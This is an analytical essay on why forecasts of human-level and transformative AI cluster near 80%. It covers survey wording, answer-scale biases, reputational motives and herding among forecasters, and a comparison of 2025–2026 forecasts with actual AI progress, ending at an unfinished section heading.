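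Neither format gives a probability that HLMI is ever built. A few people who named years wrote enormous numbers, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Some of them presumably meant "never". To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three figures. The curve always rises toward 100% eventually, so an answer meant as "never" becomes a very late arrival.

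Wording doesn't always matter this much. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked three versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the average answer was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% across all three.

### The XPT's follow-up survey

The XPT produced a much stranger gap. Its superforecasters gave a median probability of 75% that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but in the follow-up survey their medians were only 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070.

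Part of the difference comes from the deadline. The tournament's superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. If the yearly rate is constant between those dates, that implies about 50% by 2070. The earlier deadline accounts for roughly 25 of the 62 percentage points between 75% and 13%. It can't account for the rest, because 13% by 2070 is lower than even their 20.5% by 2050.

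The definitions differ too. The follow-up's AGI had to replace human labour cheaply or change the world as much as that would, whereas under Bostrom's definition AGI could exist while robots were still too clumsy or expensive to replace plumbers. This difference plausibly accounts for some of the remaining 37 points, though perhaps not all.

The respondents were also mostly different people. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up question on AGI, but at most 32 had forecast Bostrom's affirmation in the tournament. Those who chose the AI questions may have already been more impressed by AI. The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates, so people may have answered with less thought. ChatGPT appeared just as the follow-up began, but that should have raised the estimates.

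The very low figures for transformative AI are mostly a matter of definition, since the follow-up equated it with 15% growth. But here the respondents also contradicted themselves. The same survey asked about 15% growth by 2100 without mentioning transformative AI:

| Median answer in the follow-up survey | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
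| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Both columns describe the same event, but the second allows thirty more years, so it could not be lower if everyone had been consistent. The label "transformative AI" seems to have made rapid growth sound more likely, especially to people who specialise in AI.

The answer format also mattered. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Apparently, many people who agree that AGI will arrive in that time still give it a probability below 50%.

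Differences in deadline and definition could explain most of the drop from 75% to 13%, but the exact share is unknown because the organisers didn't ask the same people about both definitions with the same deadline. Neither figure can safely be taken as the superforecasters' settled view.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of this kind, a 750,000-fold difference between median answers, comes from questions about human extinction. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave the odds of various events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

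This test changed both the scale and the examples, so the scale may not explain the whole difference. People asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100. Someone who vaguely thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning to distinguish it from 1 in 10,000. A list of rare events makes tiny numbers easier to think of, but it can also lead people to choose a number near one of the examples, so the 1 in 15 million estimate is not obviously closer to what respondents believed.

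The same problem affects very high probabilities. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will exist by 2100 has to choose between 95%, 99% and 99.9%, which look almost identical on a percentage scale, even though they imply a 1 in 20, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance that it won't. Asking people for the chance that AGI won't arrive, in the form "1 in N", might produce quite different forecasts, but the main AI surveys ask for percentages or years.

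### "Fifty-fifty", even splits and random error

Psychologists have identified several ways in which answers drift towards the middle even when nobody intends it. (Some forecasters also shade their answers deliberately, which is a separate matter.)

The simplest of these effects is that some people answer 50% to mean "I don't know". When people supply their own probability, they give 50% more often than the frequency of nearby answers would suggest. *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) argues that many of these people use "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech, meaning that they have no idea how likely the event is rather than that it is exactly as likely as not.

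Later experiments support this reading. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) found fewer answers of 50% when people were shown an explicit scale from 0% to 100%, which encouraged them to think in numbers. Seeing a scale shouldn't have changed the answers of people who really believed the chance was 50%. AI Impacts' median of exactly 50% for HLMI within 40 years may include some 50% answers that weren't real estimates, but people can also sincerely believe the chance is 50%.

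Estimates also depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) asked people to assign probabilities to a list of possible outcomes, and varied how the list was divided. In five studies, the answers leaned towards giving every listed option the same probability. Fox and Clemen attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and then not adjusting far enough. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

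The 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey may contain an example. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI for humanity, so an even split would have been 20% each. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers as 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Only the first three are close to 20%. Respondents may have been pulled partway towards an even split, or they may have thought the first three outcomes were about equally likely. Only asking a second group about a differently divided list could show which explanation is right.

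The third effect is random error. Suppose a forecaster's considered judgement is 97%, but on any given day her answer is equally likely to err by 10 points in either direction. She will say 87% when she errs low and 100%, the top of the scale, when she errs high. Her average answer is 93.5%, because there is more room for error below her judgement than above it.

In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used this idea to explain why people's probabilities seemed too cautious in some experiments and too extreme in others. They reanalysed three earlier studies and found both patterns in the same data. People looked too cautious when their answers were grouped by the true probability of the event, and overconfident when the answers were grouped by the probability they stated. A model that added random error to an underlying judgement reproduced both patterns.

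Random error is hard to correct. People whose judgement is 97% give lower answers on average, but some people who answer 97% have a lower judgement and erred upwards. Adding a few points to every high answer would make their forecasts worse.

### What survives in the published figures

These effects differ in how much they move a median. Imagine 100 forecasters who all believe 97%. If ten of them write 50% because they feel lost, the average falls to 92%, but the median stays at 97%. Random error also leaves the median at 97%, as long as answers are equally likely to be too high and too low. Real forecasters disagree more than this, so their median would still shift, but the shift should be small. Most of the figures for 2100, including those from LEAP and the XPT, are medians. Samotsvety's 81% is an average, so these errors can move it more.

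Averaging can pull a forecast towards the middle even when everyone reports what they believe. If two forecasters give 90% and 99.9%, their average is about 95%. The second thinks failure is a hundred times less likely than the first does, but this difference barely affects the average. Adamczewski discusses using the geometric mean of odds instead, which would give about 99%. He estimates that ordinary averaging of the AI Impacts answers has roughly the same effect as refusing to believe any probability below 10% or above 90%.

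An average can also fall in the middle when very few forecasts do. In the 2023 answers on occupations, Adamczewski found one large group of forecasts near 0% and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100. These groups come partly from the curves fitted to people's answers, but many respondents wrote 0% or 100% themselves, so AI researchers as a group are evidently willing to use the ends of the scale.

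Even splitting is the effect most likely to move a median, because it can shift everyone's answer at once. A simple formula describes it:

$$\text{reported} = w \times \text{belief} + \frac{1-w}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $w$ is the weight people put on what they actually believe, with the rest going to an even split. A plain question about whether something will happen has two options, yes and no. If $w$ is 0.7 and a forecaster believes 97%, she reports

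$$0.7 \times 0.97 + \frac{0.3}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The table shows what happens to other beliefs when there are two options.

| Belief | Reported if $w$ is 0.7 | Reported if $w$ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 83% | 92% |
| 80% | 71% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% | 23% |
| 3% | 17% | 8% |

When a form offers more than two options, the answer depends on how the options are divided as well as on what the forecaster believes. Suppose the form offers "before 2050", "2050 to 2100", "after 2100" and "never". The same forecaster, with $w$ still at 0.7, now gives "never" about 10% and the three date ranges a combined 90% or so. If the form instead offers "built" and four separate reasons why it might never be built, she gives "built" only 74%. A survey designer could therefore raise the reported lifetime probability from 74% to 90% by changing only the options.

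The pull is probably weaker than this example assumes. With two options and a $w$ of 0.7, every answer would fall between 15% and 85%. But the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which requires a $w$ of at least 0.98. The tournament's AI experts gave an 87% chance that he would do so by 2100, which is also outside the range.

Still, $w$ may differ between questions. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge weakens the pull, and in 2022 forecasters knew far more about the next eight years than about the next eighty. A superforecaster might confidently give AGI by 2030 a low probability but drift towards 50% for 2100. If so, the long-range figures are less trustworthy. LEAP's 80% for AGI before 2100 would correspond to a belief of 93% if $w$ is 0.7, 83% if it is 0.9 and 81% if it is 0.98. No one has measured $w$ for forecasts of this kind, so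 the correction could be large or negligible.

### Low estimates rise too

Correcting for even splitting raises estimates above 50% and lowers those below it. With a $w$ of 0.7, the XPT superforecasters' 75% for AGI by 2100 becomes about 85%, but their 20.5% for AGI by 2050 becomes about 8%. Anyone who uses the correction to make AGI by 2100 look more likely also has to accept that it makes AGI by 2050 look much less likely.

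The estimates of disaster would shrink too, and small numbers would change the most. If $w$ is 0.9, a person who believes there is a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 reports about 6%, the same as the median expert estimate in the XPT. The "1 in X" test also suggests that percentages may overstate what people believe about very unlikely events. Smaller risks of disaster would make it a little more likely that AI comes first, but only if people's underlying beliefs about disaster were accurate, and a bias in how people report their beliefs is not evidence of whether they are.

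Question wording and answer scales could explain why forecasters with quite different views all give estimates near 80%. But these effects don't show that forecasters believe a higher probability than they report, because someone who believes 80% and isn't influenced by the wording or scale would give the same answer. Even if some forecasters believe 93% and report 80%, they may be wrong to believe 93%, so these effects can't show that the real probability is above 80%.

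An experiment could tell these cases apart. Researchers could ask a random half of a panel for the chance of AGI by 2100, and ask the other half to divide 100% among four periods up to 2100 and a fifth option, "not by 2100". If both halves left about 20% for "not by 2100", dividing probability evenly among the options could hardly explain the 80%. If the second half left much less, the list format would account for part of the published figure.

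## Motives, reputation and imitation among forecasters

Forecasters may also choose middling numbers because of how their estimates will look to other people. Giving transformative AI a 2% chance of ever being built may seem dismissive, and giving it 99.9% may seem fanatical. A figure like 80% sounds careful but is still high enough to justify spending money and attention on the subject. Forecasters could settle on such a number without noticing that how it sounds had influenced them.

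A simple formula makes this "motivated middle" hypothesis more precise:

$$\text{reported} = (1-h) \times \text{belief} + h \times \text{respectable number}$$

Here $h$ is the weight a forecaster gives, knowingly or not, to sounding respectable. Suppose she believes 97% and reports 80%. If the most respectable number is 50%, $h$ must be about 0.36. If it is 75%, $h$ must be about 0.77, which means concern for appearances would influence her answer more than her belief does. The formula has the same form as the one for even splitting, so we can't tell from the published answers alone which effect produced them.

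The risk of being proved wrong does little to keep this motive in check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that AI forecasters get almost no such feedback. Whether transformative AI will ever be built is an extreme case, because someone might still build it as long as people survive. A forecaster who answers 80% is also safe whatever happens, because she can say that she called AI likely if it arrives, or that she allowed for a 20% chance of failure if it hasn't arrived by 2100.

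### Where the idea comes from

The hypothesis combines ideas that several people have put forward separately. The best-known source, *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), starts by describing a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke came into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that the same fear stops people from saying that AGI might be near.

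Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's earlier confidence had been "socially desirable verbal behavior" meant to dampen hype and win applause.

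The silence does suggest that the panelists were less sure than they had sounded. But they may have been reluctant to make a claim that anyone could check two years later, and a person can reasonably think AGI is far off without knowing which smaller advances will come first. In 2017 the respectable view among researchers was that AGI was decades away, so the social pressure in Yudkowsky's story would have pushed forecasts later more than toward the middle.

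"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* claims that estimates of it tended to rise after many people rejected the argument that even a minuscule risk matters if enough future lives are at stake. If so, some people may have raised their estimates because small ones no longer persuaded anyone that the risk deserved attention. The commenter offers no data and concedes that other things were happening in AI at the time.

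A few forecasters have described feeling pressure to match other people's estimates. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard felt an impulse to give a higher, more cautious number, but attributed it "only" to "a desire to herd toward the predictions of other people". Bouchard resisted it because herding is a bad practice, and because many people who confidently expect AGI soon don't seem to know that most experts disagree with them.

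In the 2020 discussion *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, one participant expected AI much sooner than most people did and wrote, "Either I'm wrong and I'll look foolish, or I'm right and we're doomed." Another participant called the forecast very extreme and wanted to bet against it.

These two people noticed the pressure and published their unusual forecasts anyway. Their remarks show that the pressure exists, but not how many other forecasters gave in to it, since anyone who did so without noticing couldn't report it.

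### Motives that push the other way

Not every motive favours a middling answer:

- **Money:** a company that needs investors benefits if they think AGI is likely and close.
- **Consistency:** a critic who has said for years that AGI is impossible may lose face by raising her estimate, just as an enthusiast may by lowering his.
- **Comfort:** people may prefer not to think about a frightening prospect. Yudkowsky suggests that some researchers like to believe there is no useful safety work to do yet, because they can then work on things that interest them more.
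- **Hope:** someone who thinks AI will cure ageing may want to believe that it will come in time.
- **Influence:** someone who expects readers to discount her warning may exaggerate it to compensate.

Forecasters do discuss how their numbers will look, as in the debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in the comments on Ord's *Broad timelines*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median year of 2028 by the time the scenario came out. One commenter thought that public figures in AI should lean towards later dates, because people will call them idiots if 2027 passes uneventfully. Another replied that it could be just as prudent to warn about something that might come sooner than people expect, even if it is less than 50% likely. One of the scenario's authors said that rewriting a nearly finished draft for 2028 would have taken a lot of work, and that how well the scenario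 would spread hadn't been an explicit consideration.

If these motives were strong, they would tend to spread forecasts out. Forecasters favoured by investors would say 99%, critics would say 5%, and the average of each group of forecasters would be close to 80% only by coincidence.

### Dates within a lifetime or a career

Researchers have tested one of these motives, hope, fairly directly. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers tended to expect it around the time they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, generalized this into the "Maes-Garreau law", that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before they die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept Maes's data.

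Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is close to what chance would give. If the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over sixty years, for instance, about 17% would fall within that ten-year window. An earlier version of the test, in *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37 (16%).

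AI Impacts checked the law in another way. If everybody expected AI at the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against wishful thinking in general, but adds that the law may still hold for uploading, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI.

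Armstrong and Sotala also looked at a motive that resembles the motivated middle. A researcher who says AI is about twenty years away can claim to be working on something important, and nobody can prove her wrong until late in her career. In the database, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away.

They also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, but this comparison rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

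| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The samples behind this table are small, but the results partly fit the career motive. AGI researchers, whose careers depend most on AGI being achievable, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. Futurists chose it nearly as often, which is harder to explain because they have no research careers to protect. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to go into AGI research, so the belief may have led to the career.

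Honest forecasters can also keep saying "twenty years" for decades. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the wait for AI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is twenty, no matter how many have already failed. Likewise, someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year should always expect to wait about twenty more years.

### Imitation and persuasion

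Forecasts could also cluster because forecasters copy each other. Copying seems to have been rare in the older predictions. In an online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a commenter who linked to the data had the impression that predictors hardly ever cited one another and mostly made individual guesses. Today's forecasters read each other's work much more. Samotsvety's members discussed Carlsmith's report before giving their figures, and Hadshar reports that XPT teams cited Cotra's model and Karnofsky's forecasts.

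During the XPT's four months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled. In forecasts of the date of advanced AI, the superforecasters' spread fell by 38% and the AI experts' rose by 35%.

Superforecasters could have produced this narrowing by imitating each other or by persuading each other with good arguments. The tournament encouraged both. Forecasters worked in teams and could win prizes for well-argued explanations. They were also rewarded for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, which may have drawn their own answers towards those predictions. Teams cited other people's opinions as arguments, noting for example that those who had thought longest about the subject tended to expect AI sooner.

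The AI experts' growing disagreement suggests that they were not under very strong pressure to conform. But only five of them answered the question about Bostrom, so one person could have caused the whole increase in disagreement. For example, if five experts start at 80%, 85%, 87%, 90% and 95%, and the first drops to 50%, the standard deviation more than triples while the median stays at 87%.

Imitation within a group also can't explain why the group's answers centre on one number rather than another. If the respectable number in the formula above is the group's median and $h$ is 0.42, everyone moves 42% of the way to the median, which reduces the spread by 42% but leaves the median unchanged. So if the superforecasters' 75% is too low, the cause must be something other than copying each other.

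Copying an earlier forecast is different, because it can shift the whole group. Suppose the first forecaster to publish says 80%. Nine others, who all privately believe 95%, then publish one after another, each giving equal weight to her own view and to the average of the figures already published. The ten published figures average about 90%, but they would have averaged 93.5% if the nine had ignored the earlier figures. A reader who treats the ten as independent would also overestimate how much evidence supports them.

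### Groups with opposite stakes

If self-interest strongly shaped forecasts, groups with different interests should give very different answers. Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough comparison. They describe participants in the AGI conferences as committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. The most cited AI authors were older, mostly did technical work, and had less reason to promote that goal. Yet their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, only a decade later than the conference participants' 2040, and their average year was 2072, compared with 2073 for the participants.

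The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median top-cited author gave 50%. Conviction or self-interest could explain that gap. Either way, the gap shows that the survey could detect large differences between the groups, so their near-agreement on the date of HLMI is evidence that opposing interests had little effect on it.

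This evidence counts against motives that differ between groups, such as ambition or professional pride. It doesn't count against the motivated middle, which predicts agreement, because people with opposite interests may share a wish to sound sensible. The two groups' interests aren't exactly opposite either, since a famous AI researcher also gains if people think AI will be important.

If forecasters give middling numbers to protect their reputations, they should give more extreme ones when nobody will know who they are. Carlsmith's two anonymous reviewers fit this pattern, since they gave the two highest probabilities that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If anonymity made no difference, the chance that these two of the twelve reviewers would give the two highest answers would be 1 in 66. But nobody had proposed this test before seeing the answers, and one of the two may have meant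 "more than 0.99%", which would be the lowest figure of all. Anonymous reviewers may also differ from named ones in other ways. For example, they may be more likely to work for AI companies and expect faster progress for that reason.

The "never" boxes in Müller and Bostrom's survey are a larger but equally ambiguous piece of evidence. The survey reported forecasts only as group results, so respondents had little reputation to protect, and about five in six responses implied a lifetime probability of 90% or more. People may give high numbers when their individual forecasts won't be published, but the form also asked for the year of a 90% chance, which may have encouraged the same answers.

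### Moderation for good reasons

A forecaster may have good reasons to give a less extreme number than her own arguments suggest. One is that the arguments might be wrong. Suppose they imply a 97% chance that transformative AI is ever built, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that they contain a serious mistake, in which case she would say 50%. Her overall probability should be

$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.88$$

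The same reasoning can raise a low estimate. *Views on when AGI comes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years. Its author says the figure would be lower if it did not allow for uncertainty about the model.

The weak point in such calculations is the fallback number. Someone who falls back on 50% only because it sounds neutral is still letting the motive for giving a middling answer shape her estimate. A better fallback would come from evidence, such as how often scientists succeed in building ambitious technologies that seem possible. If that evidence supported a fallback of 90%, her answer would be about 96%.

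Disagreement is another good reason for moderation. If equally well-informed people have seen the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, a forecaster should usually move some way towards them. This can mean moving away from the middle, as when someone at 80% finds that their best-informed colleagues all say 99%. Bouchard points out that it also matters whom a forecaster chooses to follow, because a forecast that looks extreme among effective altruists looks much less unusual beside those of AI experts or superforecasters.

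Deference can make a group's forecasts less informative even when it makes each person's forecast more accurate, as in the example of the ten forecasters. A commenter on Ord's post tries to avoid this by stating probabilities closer to their own view, formed with as little deference as possible. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. Deferring more would make the commenter's forecast slightly wider and its median slightly later.

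Ord argues for humility about dates because the evidence isn't strong enough to pin down when AI will transform the world, but his argument doesn't require a middling probability that it ever will. According to another comment on the post, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence is 2027 and his 90th is 2195. That forecast is extremely uncertain about the date, but it implies at least a 90% chance that superintelligence is eventually built. A forecaster who says 80% "to be humble" may be mistaking uncertainty about the date for uncertainty about whether it will happen at all.

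### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing who sees a forecast and what the forecaster sees first. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a large panel that their answers will appear under their names, and promise the other half complete anonymity. Everyone would give two probabilities that transformative AI is ever built, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also takes other people's views into account.

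If concern for reputation pulls answers towards the middle, the named forecasters should give less extreme numbers than the anonymous ones. Reasoned deference should produce no such difference, because disagreement among experts is an equally good reason to moderate private and public forecasts. Deference should mainly affect the second probability.

To separate deference from imitation, researchers could also show some panelists a real person's forecast of 60% before they answer, and others a real person's forecast of 95%. They would vary whether the forecast came from specialists or from people who had barely thought about the subject. Someone who defers for good reasons should move much further towards a specialist's forecast, while someone who simply copies would move about as far whatever the source. Another group could see the specialists' arguments without their numbers, to measure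 how much the arguments alone persuade people.

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a 5-point difference between named and anonymous forecasters. With only 30 in each group, roughly the number of superforecasters who answered the XPT's question about Bostrom, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The latest AI Impacts survey, with 1,580 respondents, would have been large enough.

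Even a large experiment might not detect a habit that people no longer notice. A forecaster who has spent years learning which numbers sound sensible may keep choosing them when she is anonymous, because she also wants to seem sensible to herself.

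## Whether the estimates have been too cautious

We can now compare many AI forecasts with what happened, without guessing at the forecasters' motives. A forecast can be too cautious by expecting slower progress than occurs, or by staying closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. In recent years many forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress, but there is little sign that they have also stayed too close to 50%.

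### Forecasts and results since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He sits on the LEAP panel and has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also scored his own forecasts and found them too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons it would have worked well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

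The table combines his figures with two LEAP forecasts, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and one from the panel's spring 2026 survey.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
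| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Claimed in September 2026, not yet verified |

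The median expert hadn't expected a score of 33% on the programming problems until the end of 2030. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that this score meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

These six errors are not separate pieces of evidence. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made the same compromise would have predicted too little progress on nearly every measure.

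Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some background in AI, and half of them expected HLMI (here, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2030. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

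| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
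| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall, though they predicted too little progress on Cybench and too much on SWE-bench Verified. Their largest error was about money, and they also expected the public to worry much more than it did. Experts as a whole predicted slower progress than this group, so how much recent forecasts underestimated progress depends partly on whom one asks.

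*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others, initially predicted faster progress than occurred. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its market value was well behind. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their own forecasts only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Todd cites their work for a pace of 70–90% of the scenario's.

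METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November it reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says more computing power was not the cause.

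Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. In August, their most aggressive model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If nobody deliberately slows the work down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 below 50%. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

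METR's finding is less solid than the reaction to it suggests. Its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. But if the finding holds, a scenario that looked too fast in early 2026 looked too slow in November, at least on this measure.

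### Forecasts that came too early

AI's founders made the opposite mistake. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine exists yet, so Simon underestimated the wait by a factor of at least three, and even the eight years attributed to Minsky was too short by a factor of at least seven.

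Bold individual predictions still tend to fail. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 of them. By September 2026 it had graded five, four of them as misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site collects the loudest predictions, which are presumably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction as a miss whether it was six months or sixty years too early, so these misses are compatible with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

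Other aggressive forecasts have done better. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded in 2023 that the researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had been "just right" overall.

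The public forecasting site Metaculus provides a more recent example of a date moving later. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) concerns a single system that can pass several set tests, including a form of Turing test. The median answer was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 23 August 2028 by 26 July 2026. Over those 11 months, the expected wait grew from about 20 months to 25.

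The median of a forecast like this moves later as time passes without the event happening. In August 2025 the forecasters gave the system a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. By late July 2026, roughly 36% of the original probability was on dates that had already passed. Ruling out those dates and changing nothing else would have moved the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier than that, so the forecasters had apparently become more optimistic about AI progress, even though their median had moved later.

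The forecast's direction since July is unclear. An undated Metaculus list puts the median at 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than the July figure. The same list gives a 25% chance of arrival before 23 September 2026, which suggests that the list may predate the July figure rather than show a later reversal.

Repeated revisions in one direction would be better evidence of a bias than any single miss, because a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now. Some groups have revised their views in that way. AI Impacts' median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP members' answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about the level AI would reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts'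 average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### What speed implies about "ever"

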